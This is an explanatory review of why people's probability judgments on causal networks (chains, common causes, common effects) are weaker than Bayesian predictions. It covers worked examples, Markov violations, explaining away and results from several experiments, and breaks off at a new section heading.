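# Conservative judgment in causal reasoning: why people's inferences on causal networks are weaker than Bayesian predictions

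## How a causal network yields a correct answer, and what counts as a conservative one

Conservative judgment in causal reasoning is a tendency to draw weaker conclusions from causally related events than probability theory supports. For example, someone who knows that a disease usually produces a certain symptom, and then sees the symptom, will normally think the disease more likely than before, but often not by as much as they should. Psychologists study this shortfall by teaching people a small system of causes and effects, asking how probable one event is given some others, and comparing their answers with the calculated probabilities. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026) review these experiments in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* and report that people's judgments mostly rise and fall when they should, but vary less than the calculations predict.

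The shortfall is measured against the calculated answer, so it is only as well defined as that answer. The calculation is not hard, and for the networks in most of these experiments it amounts to counting cases.

### Probability on a causal network

*Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (Henrion and Druzdzel, 2013) gives an example. Harry starts sneezing at a new acquaintance's house. He may be getting a cold, or a cat may have set off his allergy. The probability of a cold is .08, and the probability that there is a cat is .10. A cat sets off the allergy with probability .8, and nothing else does. A cold and an allergy attack each cause sneezing with probability .9, and sneezing has no other cause.

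The probability that Harry has a cold, given that he is sneezing, is a conditional probability. It is written P(cold | sneezing), where the bar means "given", and it is the share of the occasions when Harry sneezes on which he has a cold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) defines conditional probability as P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

In 10,000 such visits, Harry would have a cold on 800 and sneeze on about 726 of those. On the 9,200 visits without a cold, he would sneeze on about 662, always because of a cat. He would therefore have a cold on about 726 of the 1,388 visits when he sneezes, or 52%.

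Bayes' rule gives the same figure in fewer steps. It multiplies the odds of a cold before the sneeze, 8 to 92, by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of sneezing with a cold (.907) divided by the probability of sneezing without one (.072). The ratio is 12.6, so the new odds are about 1.1 to 1, or a probability of .52. When Henrion and Druzdzel gave people this puzzle and asked them to think aloud, most judged the cold about as likely as not.

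Harry knows that colds make people sneeze. Reasoning from cause to effect in this way is predictive inference. His question calls for diagnostic inference, which goes from effect to cause. Bayes' rule links the probabilities in the two directions, which can differ widely. Here P(sneezing | cold) is .91 and P(cold | sneezing) is .52.

A causal network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, with probabilities attached. Harry's network has an arrow from cat to allergy, one from allergy to sneezing, and one from cold to sneezing. Ambuehl and colleagues trace the framework to the computer scientist Judea Pearl in the 1980s. The modeller needs to supply only the probability of each variable given its direct causes. Multiplying these gives the probability of every complete state of affairs (such as cat, allergy, no cold, sneezing), and any conditional probability can be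 calculated from those.

Experiments on causal reasoning mostly use networks of three variables, arranged in one of three ways. In a chain, X→Y→Z, one variable causes a second, which causes a third, as when a cat causes an allergy attack, which causes sneezing. In a common cause network, X←Y→Z, one variable causes two others, as when a cat causes both an allergy attack and paw marks on the furniture. In a common effect network, X→Y←Z, two variables can each cause a third, as a cold and an allergy can each cause sneezing.

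### Thirty-two people

Rottman and Hastie (2015), in *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?*, taught these three networks to 51 undergraduates. The variables were amounts of substances in the human body, such as serotonin, epinephrine and dopamine, and each was either high or low. For each network, the students saw a diagram of the arrows and then data on 32 healthy people, one person at a time. They then estimated, for example, how many of 20 new people with a high amount of one substance and an unknown amount of another would have a high amount of the third.

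The 32 people divided up as follows, according to which of the three variables were high.

| High variables | People in the chain or common cause network | People in the common effect network |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y and Z | 9 | 6 |
| X and Y only | 3 | 4 |
| Y and Z only | 3 | 4 |
| X and Z only | 1 | 2 |
| X only | 3 | 4 |
| Y only | 1 | 0 |
| Z only | 3 | 4 |
| None | 9 | 8 |

*Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* (Kolvoort, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) later used the same counts, so the correct answers below apply to both sets of experiments.

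The counts come from the probabilities on the arrows. In the chain and the common cause network, an effect is high with probability .75 when its cause is high and .25 when its cause is low. The variable where the arrows start, which is X in the chain and Y in the common cause network, is high half the time. In both networks, the share of people with all three variables high is therefore .5 × .75 × .75, or about .28, which is 9 people in 32.

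That is why one column serves both networks, and the match doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Chains and common cause networks imply the same pattern of dependence among their variables, so observation alone can't distinguish them. Intervening on X would, because forcing X up makes a high Y more likely in the chain X→Y→Z but doesn't affect Y in the common cause network X←Y→Z.

### Two effects of one cause, and the Markov condition

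Suppose Y is the common cause and the question is whether Y is high. Ten people in the table have both X and Z high, and Y is high in nine of them, so P(Y | X, Z) = 9/10 = .90. If we know only that X is high, there are 16 people to consider, and Y is high in 12 of them, so P(Y | X) = 12/16 = .75. Six people have X high and Z low, and Y is high in three of them, so P(Y | X, not Z) = 3/6 = .50.

An ambiguous question, such as P(Y | X), leaves one variable unknown. In a conflict question, such as P(Y | X, not Z), the two known variables support opposite answers. Kolvoort and colleagues treat both as cases in which people's answers are especially close to 50%.

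The odds form of Bayes' rule explains the pattern. Y starts at odds of 1 to 1. A high effect is three times as probable with a high Y as with a low one (.75 against .25), so each high effect multiplies the odds by three and each low effect divides them by three. Two high effects therefore give odds of 9 to 1, while one high and one low leave the odds at 1 to 1. Stronger links give more extreme answers. In *Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments*, where an effect has probability .80 given its cause, the answers are .94 for two high effects, .80 for one high effect alone, and .50 for one high and one low.

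We can also reverse the question and infer X from a high Y. Sixteen people have a high Y, and 12 of them have a high X, so the probability that X is high is .75. Knowing Z as well does not change this probability. X is high in 9 of the 12 people with Y and Z both high, and in 3 of the 4 with Y high and Z low, which is .75 in both groups.

When Y is unknown, Z is a fair clue to X, since P(X | Z) is 10/16 and P(X | not Z) is 6/16. But all the information Z carries about X comes through Y, so Z adds nothing once Y is known. This follows from a general rule called the Markov condition, which says that once a variable's direct causes are known, only its own effects can carry further information about it. For instance, once Harry is sure that he is having an allergy attack, finding the cat should not change how likely he thinks he is to sneeze. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described the middle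 variable as "screening off" the other two from each other.

The Markov condition also applies to the chain, in both directions. Someone who lets a variable influence a judgment when the condition makes it irrelevant commits a Markov violation. *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (Rehder, 2025) gives the example of a person who treats X as informative about Z in a chain X→Y→Z even though the state of Y is known. In Rottman and Hastie's network, P(X | Y, not Z) tests for this violation. The answer should stay at .75 because Z is irrelevant once Y is known, even though Y and the low Z seem to be conflicting evidence about X.

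### Two causes of one effect, and explaining away

A common effect network also needs a rule for what happens when both causes are present, and the usual choice is the noisy-OR. Each cause that is present has its own independent chance of producing the effect, called its causal strength, and the effect occurs if at least one cause succeeds. In Rottman and Hastie's network both strengths are .50, so the effect occurs with probability .50 when one cause is present. When both are present, they both fail with probability .25, so the effect occurs with probability .75. The University of Washington's *NOISY-OR* gives the general formula as p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the two strengths, using the example of a burglary and an earthquake that can each set off an alarm. With neither cause present, the effect never occurs unless the modeller adds a "leak" to represent causes outside the diagram.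 Rottman and Hastie's network has no leak, which is why the table shows a zero.

Causal strength is not the same as the plain conditional probability of the effect given the cause. In the table P(Y | X) is 10/16, or .625, because some of the people with a high X have a high Z too. Glymour (2013), in *Psychological and Normative Theories of Causal Power and the Probabilities of Causes*, shows that a leading psychological theory of how people judge causal strength, published by Patricia Cheng in 1997, amounts to a noisy-OR for causes that promote an effect. The theory comes with a formula for extracting the strength from observed frequencies:

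strength of X = [P(Y | X) − P(Y | not X)] / [1 − P(Y | not X)]

With the counts in the table, this is (.625 − .25) / .75 = .50, the value Rottman and Hastie built in. A learner could in principle recover it without looking at Z if the two causes occur independently.

Of the 16 people with a high Z, 8 have a high X, as do 8 of the 16 with a low Z, so knowing one cause doesn't help predict the other as long as Y is unknown. The Markov condition also requires this independence, because neither cause has an arrow into it and neither is an effect of the other.

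Things change once Y turns out to be high. Of the 14 people with a high Y, 10 have a high X, so P(X | Y) = 10/14 = .71. If Z is also high, the count is 6 out of 10, so P(X | Y, Z) = .60. If Z is low, it is 4 out of 4, so P(X | Y, not Z) = 1. The fall from .71 to .60 is called explaining away, because a known cause accounts for the effect and reduces the need to suppose another one. The probability rises to 1 when Z is low because something must have produced the effect, and X is the only cause left.

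When Y and Z are both high, X is high with probability .60 rather than its initial .50, because a high Y is still weak evidence for X. Two causes are more likely to produce a high Y than one. When Z is high, Y is high with probability .75 if X is high too and .50 if X is low. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which turns even odds into 3 to 2. Under a noisy-OR, explaining away can bring the probability of a cause back towards its base rate (the probability before any evidence) but never below it. It also occurs only when the effect is present. Among people with a low Y, X is high in 2 of 6 when Z is high and in 4 of 12 when Z is low, which is one third in both cases.

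The size of the drop depends on how common and how strong the causes are. Harry's belief in a cold should fall from .52 to about .09 if he becomes certain that he is having an allergy attack, and to about .11 if he only sees the cat. His causes are rare and strong, so the drop is much larger than in the 32-case table, where the causes are common and only moderately strong. People find the qualitative pattern natural enough in a case like Harry's. In Henrion and Druzdzel's study, most said that small paw prints on the furniture should lower his belief in a cold, and that hearing a small dog bark next door, which would explain the paw prints, should raise it again.

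Not every common effect calls for explaining away. Druzdzel (2013), in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*, calls it the most common pattern of reasoning between causes, but adds that one cause can also make another more likely. Rottman and Hastie contrast flu and asthma, either of which can produce a cough, with a spark and oxygen, which produce a fire only together. According to Ambuehl and colleagues, explaining away occurs between two independent causes exactly when the presence of one reduces the factor by which the other raises the probability of the effect. A noisy-OR meets this condition. In the table, X raises the probability of a high Y from .50 to .75 when Z is high, but from 0 to .50 when Z is low.

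### Three meanings of "conservative"

Researchers use "conservative", or closely related words, for three different things, so knowing the correct answers is not enough to determine which answers are conservative.

Kolvoort and colleagues call an answer conservative when it is on the correct side of 50% but closer to 50% than the normative prediction, which is the answer that follows from the network and Bayes' rule. For example, the table gives .90 for P(Y | X, Z), so an answer of .80 is conservative.

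Attenuation means that the difference between two answers has the right sign but is too small. Ambuehl and colleagues describe judgments as varying less than predicted in this sense. It is also the natural measure for explaining away, which concerns how much a person's answer changes when they learn that the other cause is present.

In conservative updating, a person receives new evidence and changes their belief less than Bayes' rule requires. The change is measured from the person's own earlier belief, whether or not that belief was right. Ambuehl and colleagues remark that attenuation on causal networks resembles this kind of updating and may have the same source. That is a hypothesis, so the definitions of the two terms should not assume it.

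Three hypothetical people show how much the meanings of "conservative" can differ. Each estimates the probability that Y is high in the common cause network, first with no information, then after learning that X is high, and then after learning that Z is also high.

| | P(Y) | P(Y given X) | P(Y given X and Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | .50 | .75 | .90 |
| Ann | .40 | .67 | .86 |
| Ben | .60 | .82 | .93 |
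| Cleo | .80 | .89 | .94 |

Ann's answers of .67 and .86 are both too close to 50%, but only because she started too low. She updates correctly, as her odds triple at each step, from 2:3 to 2:1 to 6:1. Her answers are not attenuated either, since the last two differ by .19, more than the correct .15.

Ben also triples his odds at each step, and his answers are further from 50% than they should be. But his last two answers differ by only .11, so they are attenuated. The difference is small because he started too high, and tripling the odds raises a probability less when it is already close to 1.

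Cleo does underreact, since her odds double when they should triple. Her answers are also attenuated, but a researcher who looked only at their distance from 50% would call her overconfident.

The meanings of "conservative" often overlap. Someone who moves every answer halfway to 50% also halves the difference between any two answers, and someone who starts at exactly 50% and underreacts to a single piece of evidence ends up too near 50%. In Rottman and Hastie's networks, every variable has a base rate of .50 except the common effect, which has 14/32, so in their data a pull towards the middle of the scale is hard to distinguish from a pull towards the starting point.

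The confusion does the most harm in explaining away. A person who answers .71 to P(X | Y) and .68 to P(X | Y, Z) has explained away too little, since the drop is only .03 and should have been .11. But .68 is further from .50 than the correct answer of .60, so the answer is too extreme if judged by its distance from .50.

How well an inference can test for conservatism also depends on its correct answer. If the correct answer is .50, as for P(Y | X, not Z) in the common cause network, no answer can be conservative in the first sense. If it is 1, as for P(X | Y, not Z) in the common effect network, any wrong answer of .50 or higher counts as conservative, even if it was a careless slip.

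### What the scoring takes for granted

Researchers need a correct number to judge whether an answer is too weak, and causal statements alone do not provide one. Rottman and Hastie point out that a description such as "X and Z both cause Y" omits the strength of the causes and may not make clear how they combine. Researchers can use it to derive at most the order of the correct answers. The 32 cases, however, determine every answer exactly. Rottman and Hastie paid a bonus of 8 cents for each reply that was as close to the calculated answer as the 21-point response scale allowed.

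The calculation also assumes that people accept the network and its probabilities. Kolvoort and colleagues state that a causal network gives true answers if its structure and probabilities match reality. In an experiment, the corresponding condition is that participants reason only about the network on the screen. Rottman and Hastie therefore asked their participants to set aside what they knew of physiology and to assume that only the three variables mattered.

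A student can be scored as conservative despite reasoning correctly about a slightly different network. Suppose a student in the common effect condition suspects an unlisted cause that makes Y high in a tenth of the people who have neither X nor Z. The student has seen eight such people, all with a low Y, which is hardly enough to rule this out. With the unlisted cause included, the probability of a high Y is .55 when X is high and Z is not, and .10 when neither is high, so the correct answer to P(X | Y, not Z) is .85 instead of 1. The researcher would still score an answer of .85 as conservative.

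## What people answer on chains, common causes and common effects

In 2014 Rottman and Hastie reviewed the experiments on causal networks for *Psychological Bulletin*, and most later work starts from their conclusions. People's judgments tend to rise and fall with the correct probability, but they are less accurate in size. Answers generally lay between 50% and the normative prediction, which Kolvoort and colleagues take as a sign that people are not sensitive enough to the probabilities in the network. Ambuehl and colleagues quote the conclusion about direction in their 2026 survey, but they describe the shortfall in size as attenuation.

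Many of the answers in these experiments change in the right direction but by too little, though some are about right and a few are too strong. When people ought to explain a cause away, their answers often stay the same or move in the wrong direction. Markov violations don't fit the pattern of too little change either, because people change their answers when the correct change is zero.

### Evidence that all points the same way

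Weak inference is easiest to see when the evidence in a question doesn't conflict. Derringer and Rottman (2018), in *Comparing Mediation Inferences and Explaining Away Inferences on Three Variable Causal Structures*, gave such questions to 230 people on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The participants studied fictional microbes with three features, such as the colour of the cytoplasm, the length of the cilia and the shape of the nucleus. Derringer and Rottman built the sets of microbes to match causal networks, but did not tell participants whether or how the features were related. Participants went through 55 to 58 microbes in each set, predicting features and then seeing whether they were right, and could earn bonuses of up to 50 cents for accurate predictions. They then judged new microbes.

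One set of microbes fits a chain and a common cause network equally well. The other two sets come from common effect networks, one with frequent causes (each present about 40% of the time) and one with rare causes (13%). In the table, "present" means that a feature is in one of its two states, such as long cilia.

| Network behind the data | Known to be present | Asked about | Correct answer | Average answer |
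|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain or common cause | X | Y | .83 | .70 |
| Chain or common cause | Y | X | .83 | .73 |
| Chain or common cause | X and Z | Y | .95 | .77 |
| Common effect, frequent causes | X | Y | .77 | .63 |
| Common effect, frequent causes | X and Z | Y | .89 | .69 |
| Common effect, rare causes | X | Y | .75 | .76 |
| Common effect, rare causes | X and Z | Y | 1.00 | .72 |

The first five rows are consistent with the 2014 review. Every average is on the correct side of 50%, but only about half to 70% of the way from 50% to the correct answer. A second piece of evidence also had too little effect. In the chain or common cause data, it should have added .12 to the probability of Y, but it added .07. Derringer and Rottman say the shortfall was about as large as in earlier studies, so they see no reason to think their participants had learned unusually badly.

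The two rows for rare causes look different. The average of .76 is essentially correct. The average of .72 seems furthest from correct in the table, partly because the correct answer of 1.00 is based on a single microbe. Only one of the 57 microbes in that set had both causes present, and it happened to have the effect. The probabilities that Derringer and Rottman used to design the set would give .93 instead. It was sensible for participants to hesitate to answer 100% based on one microbe. But whether the correct answer is 1.00 or .93, the average should have gone up when a second cause was added, and it fell from .76 to .72.

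### Forwards and backwards

The average inferences from X to Y and from Y to X were nearly the same in the chain or common cause data (.70 and .73). This is weak evidence about whether predictive and diagnostic inference differ, because the participants did not know which feature caused which. Rottman and Hastie provide a better comparison, because the students in their 2015 experiment saw the arrows. The researchers found no systematic difference between inferences down the chain and inferences up the chain.

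Other experiments have found that the direction of inference matters. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a 1980 study in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked whether it is more likely that a blue-eyed mother has a blue-eyed daughter or that a blue-eyed girl has a blue-eyed mother. The two are equally likely if blue eyes are equally common in both generations, but most people thought the first was more likely. They also expected to predict a son's height from his father's more accurately than a father's height from his son's.

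One explanation is that people consider alternative causes when they reason from effect to cause but forget them when they reason from cause to effect. For example, when people infer a mother's eye color from her daughter's blue eyes, they remember that the father could also be the source, but they forget him when they predict the daughter's eye color from her mother's.

Forgetting alternative causes makes a prediction weaker. In the 32-case common effect network, for example, someone who knows that X is high and thinks only of its causal strength will put the probability of a high Y at .50 instead of .625. The error can also move a prediction in the wrong direction, as the psychologists Fernbach and Sloman found in experiments described by Brown University (2011). Participants read short statements and judged how likely some outcome was, such as wider adoption of hybrid and electric cars.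 Some statements included an extra sentence that gave a weak reason to expect the outcome. People who saw only that sentence rated it as evidence for the outcome, but those who read it as part of the statement gave lower estimates than those who read the statement without it. According to Sloman, people concentrate on the cause they have in mind and how it would produce the outcome, and neglect everything else that might produce it.

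People can give predictive answers that are too low because they put too much weight on one weak cause, even when they aren't being cautious about the evidence.

### Changes where there should be none

Markov violations show up when a question includes a variable that the Markov condition makes irrelevant. For example, people might be asked to predict one effect of a common cause when they know the states of both the cause and the other effect.

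Rottman and Hastie's 51 students earned $12 an hour plus the bonus for correct answers. After seeing the 32 people for a network, they judged each variable with the other two high, low or unknown. The explanation for an unknown variable was that the machine measuring it had broken. The students received no feedback. The table gives their average estimates of the probability that X is high, with the mirror-image questions averaged in.

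| Known | Correct answer | Chain | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y high, Z high | .75 | .78 | .77 |
| Y high, Z low | .75 | .59 | .65 |

The students should have ignored Z, but a low Z reduced their estimates by .19 in the chain and .12 in the common cause network. The 95% confidence intervals are .13 to .22 and .07 to .16, so neither difference is plausibly due to chance.

Most of the error is in the bottom row. With Y and Z both high, the students were close to correct, if anything a little too confident. With Z low, their answer of .59 was much too close to 50%. A general tendency to give conservative answers would not explain this difference between the rows. If people moved every answer the same fraction of the way towards 50%, they would still give the same answer to two questions with the same correct answer.

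In the judgments Rehder presents on a common cause network, people generally thought one effect more probable when the other was present than when it was unknown, and less probable when the other was absent. This happened whether the cause was present or absent. When the cause is absent, an effect is already improbable, so learning that the other effect is absent too makes people's answers more extreme.

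Derringer and Rottman compiled the sizes of the violations found in several studies. In Rottman and Hastie's full 2016 article in *Cognitive Psychology*, the two estimates differed by .19 in one experiment and .13 in another. Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann (2017) found differences of .06 and .15 in two conditions. Juhwa Park and Steven Sloman (2013) found practically none for some judgments (−.01 and .01) and .19 and .21 for others. Derringer and Rottman's own participants averaged .75 and .52, against correct answers of .83 and .80. Markov violations therefore typically range from 0 to 20 percentage points, which is about as large as many of the shortfalls in the table of microbes.

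This does not always happen, though. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Abigail Sussman and Daniel Oppenheimer in which the variables determined each other exactly. In chains and common cause networks, participants put nearly all the weight on the middle variable. When the two known variables were independent causes of the unknown one, participants weighted the two about equally. In a 2024 experiment by Ambuehl and Thysen, participants earned more if they picked the causal model that matched a set of correlations. About two thirds consistently picked the right model when doing so required seeing that fixing the middle variable of a chain blocks the first variable's influence on the last.

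Both experiments used abstract variables and removed most of the uncertainty about how strongly the variables were related. Rehder also found violations with abstract variables, in experiments published in 2014, so abstraction alone can't prevent them. The remaining candidates are the reduced uncertainty and, in Ambuehl and Thysen's experiment, the task, since people chose between two models instead of working out a probability within one.

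Rottman and Hastie's other 2015 experiment kept the element of chance but replaced "high" and "low" with amounts from 0 to 100. They thought amounts might help, because a participant who hears that Y is high and Z is low may suspect that both are near the middle. Fifty students saw 32 cases for each network. Each variable had a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and variables joined by an arrow had a correlation of two thirds. Students earned 10 cents for each estimate within 3 points of the correct one.

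When the variables are amounts, an inference can be described by the weight it gives each known variable. In both the chain and the common cause network, the best estimate of X changes by .67 points for each point of Y and does not depend on Z, so the correct weights are .67 and 0. In the common cause network, students gave Y too little weight (95% interval .32 to .61) and Z too much (.06 to .31). In the chain, the intervals for Y (.48 to .75) and Z (−.06 to .20) both included the correct weight.

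With the weights for the common cause network at the midpoints of their intervals, the students' estimate of X is about 13 points above average when Y and Z are both 20 points above average, which is correct. If Z is instead 20 points below average, their estimate drops to less than 6 points above average, although the correct answer is still 13. The pattern is much the same as with "high" and "low". The misplaced weight on Z makes up for the missing weight on Y when the evidence agrees, but adds to the error when the evidence conflicts.

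### Two causes with a known effect

In Rottman and Hastie's experiment with variables that were "high" or "low", the students correctly treated the two causes as independent when the effect was unknown. The correct answer was .50 whether the other cause was high or low, and their answers averaged .52 and .51. When the variables were amounts, however, they gave the other cause a weight of .23 to .48, although the correct weight was zero. Rehder's participants also treated independent causes as if they tended to occur together.

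People's answers are least accurate when the effect is known, which is when they should explain away. The students' average estimates of the probability that X is high, given that Y is high, were as follows.

| The other cause, Z | Correct answer | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.00 | .69 |
| Unknown | .71 | .59 |
| High | .60 | .70 |

The answers in the top two rows are conservative, and the one in the bottom row is too strong. More importantly, the answers are in the wrong order. Learning that Z is high should have lowered the estimate by .11 but raised it by .11 (95% interval for the rise: .06 to .16). The estimates for a low and a high Z should have been .40 apart but were practically the same.

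Other experiments have found a difference in the correct direction, but always a small one. Derringer and Rottman report their own results and several earlier ones. Each result is how much higher people judged the probability of one cause when the other cause was absent than when it was present.

| Experiment | Correct difference | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Rottman and Hastie 2016, first experiment | .40 | −.01 |
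| Rottman and Hastie 2016, second experiment | .67 | .17 |
| Rehder and Waldmann 2017, two conditions | .46 | about .15 and .25 |
| Derringer and Rottman, frequent causes | .35 | .09 |
| Derringer and Rottman, rare causes | .46 | .03 |

The first row repeats the correct and average differences from the 2015 experiment, so it should not count as an independent failure. Neither of Derringer and Rottman's own differences was statistically significant. With frequent causes, their participants answered .53 when the other cause was present (.47 was correct) and .62 when it was absent (.82 was correct). Most of the shortfall in the difference between these answers therefore comes from underestimating the probability of a cause when the other is absent.

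The experiment with amounts gave a more encouraging result. Rottman and Hastie suspected that people might find explaining away easier with amounts, and they illustrate why with an example in which a child's IQ is exactly the average of the parents' IQs. If the child's IQ is 100 and the mother's is 120, the father's must be 80, and it is fairly obvious that one parent's IQ has to be above the child's and the other's below it.

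The relation in the network the students learned was looser than that, but the same logic applies. The correct weights are 1.20 for the effect and −.80 for the other cause. The students' 95% intervals were .87 to 1.20 for the effect and −.42 to −.14 for the other cause. If the effect is 20 points above average and the other cause is average, the best estimate of X is 24 points above average. If the other cause is also 20 points above average, the estimate should fall by 16 points, to 8 above average. With the students' weights, it would fall by only 3 to 8 points. So the students explained away, but by at most about half the correct amount. This is the only result for common effects in Rottman and Hastie's 2015 experiments that "right direction, too little" describes well.

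### How much explaining away is correct?

Psychologists studied explaining away, usually under the name "discounting", long before they used causal networks. *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another* (Khemlani and Oppenheimer, 2010) reports that some researchers thought people discounted too little, others too much, and others about the right amount. Some experiments had found that people judged a cause to be less likely than its base rate, which a noisy-OR never allows.

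The response scale was part of the problem. Many early experiments used a single scale with the person at one end and the situation at the other, so any answer closer to one cause was further from the other. A 1998 review by John McClure observed that many discounting effects disappear when people can rate the causes separately.

The disagreement also lasted because researchers had no agreed standard for how much explaining away is correct. Michael Morris and Richard Larrick supplied one in 1995. Khemlani and Oppenheimer report that, under this standard, the correct amount depends on how probable a cause was beforehand, how reliably it produces the effect, whether the causes tend to occur together, and how many possible causes there are. A small drop is therefore not an error in itself. Someone who believes that two causes usually occur together, for example, has good reason to explain away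 less.

Morris and Larrick also ran an experiment, described by Ambuehl and colleagues, that made the probabilities explicit. Participants read an essay in favour of Fidel Castro. They knew there was a 50% chance that the author had freely chosen which side to take. Otherwise, the author had been told to write for or against Castro, with equal probability.

We can calculate the correct answers if we assume that authors with a free choice write what they believe. A supporter of Castro then writes a favourable essay with probability .75 (always when free, and half the time when assigned), and an opponent does so with probability .25. A favourable essay therefore triples the odds that the author is a supporter. A reader who initially thought that one author in five supported Castro should now put the probability at 43%. If the reader then learns that the author's position was randomly assigned,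 the essay is no longer evidence of the author's view, and the probability should return to 20%.

Participants' belief that the author favoured Castro did drop significantly when they learned about the random assignment. So adults can explain away a cause when the alternative fully accounts for the effect and they know how it works. Young children can too, if chance plays no part. Ambuehl and colleagues describe experiments in which several objects together set off a machine. When children learned that one of the objects was enough to set it off, they became less inclined to think that another was also a cause.

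### Evidence that is itself uncertain

Outside the laboratory, we often don't know for certain that the effect has occurred. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020) studied this situation in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, using a story about tropical islands where three types of mosquito, Reb, Mar and Murb, transmit Ling fever. In any month, each type has a 70% chance of giving a person an infected bite. A Reb bite causes the fever 90% of the time, a Mar bite 50% and a Murb bite 10%. Of the people with the fever, 90% have a purple rash. The chance of a rash for other reasons is 10%.

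In some questions the participants learned that a person had the fever, and in others only that the person had the rash. They then learned whether one type of mosquito had bitten the person and said whether a bite from another type was now more likely, less likely or equally likely. They did not have to give a number, so the experiment tested only whether they got the direction right.

If someone has the fever, the probability of a Reb bite is about 85%. It falls to 81% if a Mar mosquito has also bitten them, a drop known as explaining away. It rises to 97% if no Mar mosquito has bitten them, an increase Cruz and colleagues call augmentation. The table shows how the 37 participants' answers divided, averaged over questions about Reb and Mar.

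| Known about the person | Other mosquito | Correct change, in points | "Less likely" | "Equally likely" | "More likely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | Has bitten | −4 | 35% | 57% | 8% |
| Rash | Has bitten | −5 | 38% | 54% | 8% |
| Fever | Has not bitten | +16 | 1% | 32% | 66% |
| Rash | Has not bitten | +11 | 11% | 32% | 57% |
| No fever | Has bitten | 0 | 42% | 50% | 8% |
| No fever | Has not bitten | 0 | 32% | 43% | 24% |

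Accuracy seems to have depended on the size of the correct change. Most participants got the direction right when the change was more than 10 points, but when it was 4 or 5 points, they did no better than chance at choosing among the three answers, and more than half said that nothing had changed. Whether they knew about the fever or only about the rash made little difference.

Another possibility is that ruling a cause out is easier to reason about than confirming one. Cruz and colleagues think this is less likely because of how people answered another question, in which the person had no rash and the other mosquito had not bitten. The probability should then fall by about 4 points, but most people missed this change too. The researchers add that an experiment that systematically varied the size of the change would be a better test.

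Answering "equally likely" is understandable when the probability only falls from 85% to 81%. Differences this small probably account for some failures to explain away, particularly in experiments where the causes are very common, as the mosquito bites are. But they do not account for Rottman and Hastie's results, where the students missed a difference of .40.

The last two rows of the table test something different. If the causes work independently and the person certainly has no fever, a bite from one mosquito tells us nothing about whether the other has bitten. Half of the participants or fewer gave this answer. When one mosquito had bitten, 42% thought a bite from the other was less likely. This would make sense if they believed two bites together were especially dangerous, which the story didn't rule out.

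### One clue, or two that disagree

The 2014 review was about weak inferences in general. According to Kolvoort and colleagues, Rottman and Hastie found in their 2016 article that judgments were particularly close to 50% for ambiguous questions and conflict questions.

The 2015 averages fit this description. When Y and Z were both high, the students' estimates for X were .78, .77 and .70 in the three networks, none of which is too close to .50. On the conflict questions, their estimates were .59 and .65 instead of .75, and .69 instead of 1. On the ambiguous question about a cause of a known effect, their estimate was .59 instead of .71.

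However, the correct answer to a conflict question about the middle variable, such as P(Y | X, not Z), is close to 50% in all three of the 32-case networks, so only conflict questions about X or Z can show that people are too cautious.

For ambiguous questions, the microbe experiment gives a less clear result. In the chain or common cause data, people's answers moved about 60% of the way from 50% to the correct answer, whether they knew one feature or two that agreed. With frequent causes of a common effect, the figure was just under half in both cases. Answers based on one feature were closer to 50%, but so were the correct answers. Conflicting features weakened inferences much more. When the middle feature was present and the irrelevant one absent, the correct answer was 80%, but the average answer was 52%, barely above 50%.

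### Averages and individuals

All the figures so far are averages, and an average inference can be weak even if most people's inferences are not. Rottman and Hastie checked individual answers for Markov violations by comparing six answers that each student gave when the irrelevant variable was high with six that the same student gave when it was low. Of the 51 students, 44 gave higher answers on average when it was high. The difference was statistically significant for 19 of them, even though each test used only 12 answers. Chance would produce one or two such students. The other 7 students went the other way, but none did so significantly. Markov violations are therefore widespread, though their strength varies from person to person.

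People also vary in how much they explain away. In the experiment with amounts, the median student gave the other cause a weight of −.44, about half of the correct −.80. Only 5 of the 50 students had a weight beyond −.80, but about half would have if their errors were centred on the correct value. People may have been more sharply divided in Rehder's 2014 experiments. Cruz and colleagues report that participants in those experiments tended to judge a cause equally likely whatever the state of the other cause, even when they should have explained it away. The proposed explanation was that the average combined two groups, one that reasoned causally and one that merely associated the variables.

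Derringer and Rottman show that answers to the questions about explaining away and irrelevant features were widely scattered, often with peaks at 0, 50% and 100%. The plain inferences in the microbe experiment have not been examined as closely, but answers to them also varied widely. Where the correct answer was .83, the average answer was .70 with a standard deviation of .25, so it cannot be that nearly everyone answered about .70.

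Very different sets of answers could produce those numbers. Suppose four in five people answered exactly .83, and one in five had learned the relation the wrong way round and answered .17. The average would be .70 and the standard deviation .26. Real answers were surely messier, but the example shows that an average can look conservative even if no individual gave a conservative answer.

Researchers therefore have to decide what to do with participants who seem to have misunderstood. In the first experiment by Kolvoort and colleagues, which also put people under time pressure, answering 50% to every question would have produced an average error of 18 percentage points. Fifteen of the 41 participants did worse than that. Kolvoort and colleagues left them out of the main analysis because they might have been answering systematically on the wrong side of 50%, which would pull the averages towards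 the middle even if everyone else reasoned correctly.

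## Conservatism in balls-and-urns tasks and its first explanations

People's answers are also too weak in balls-and-urns tasks, where they see draws from one of several containers of known composition and judge which container it is. Psychologists knew this decades before they began to study causal networks. Someone who gives a weak answer about a causal network may have misunderstood the causes, but that is harder to argue for a balls-and-urns task because it has no causal story to misunderstand.

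### From radar screens to poker chips

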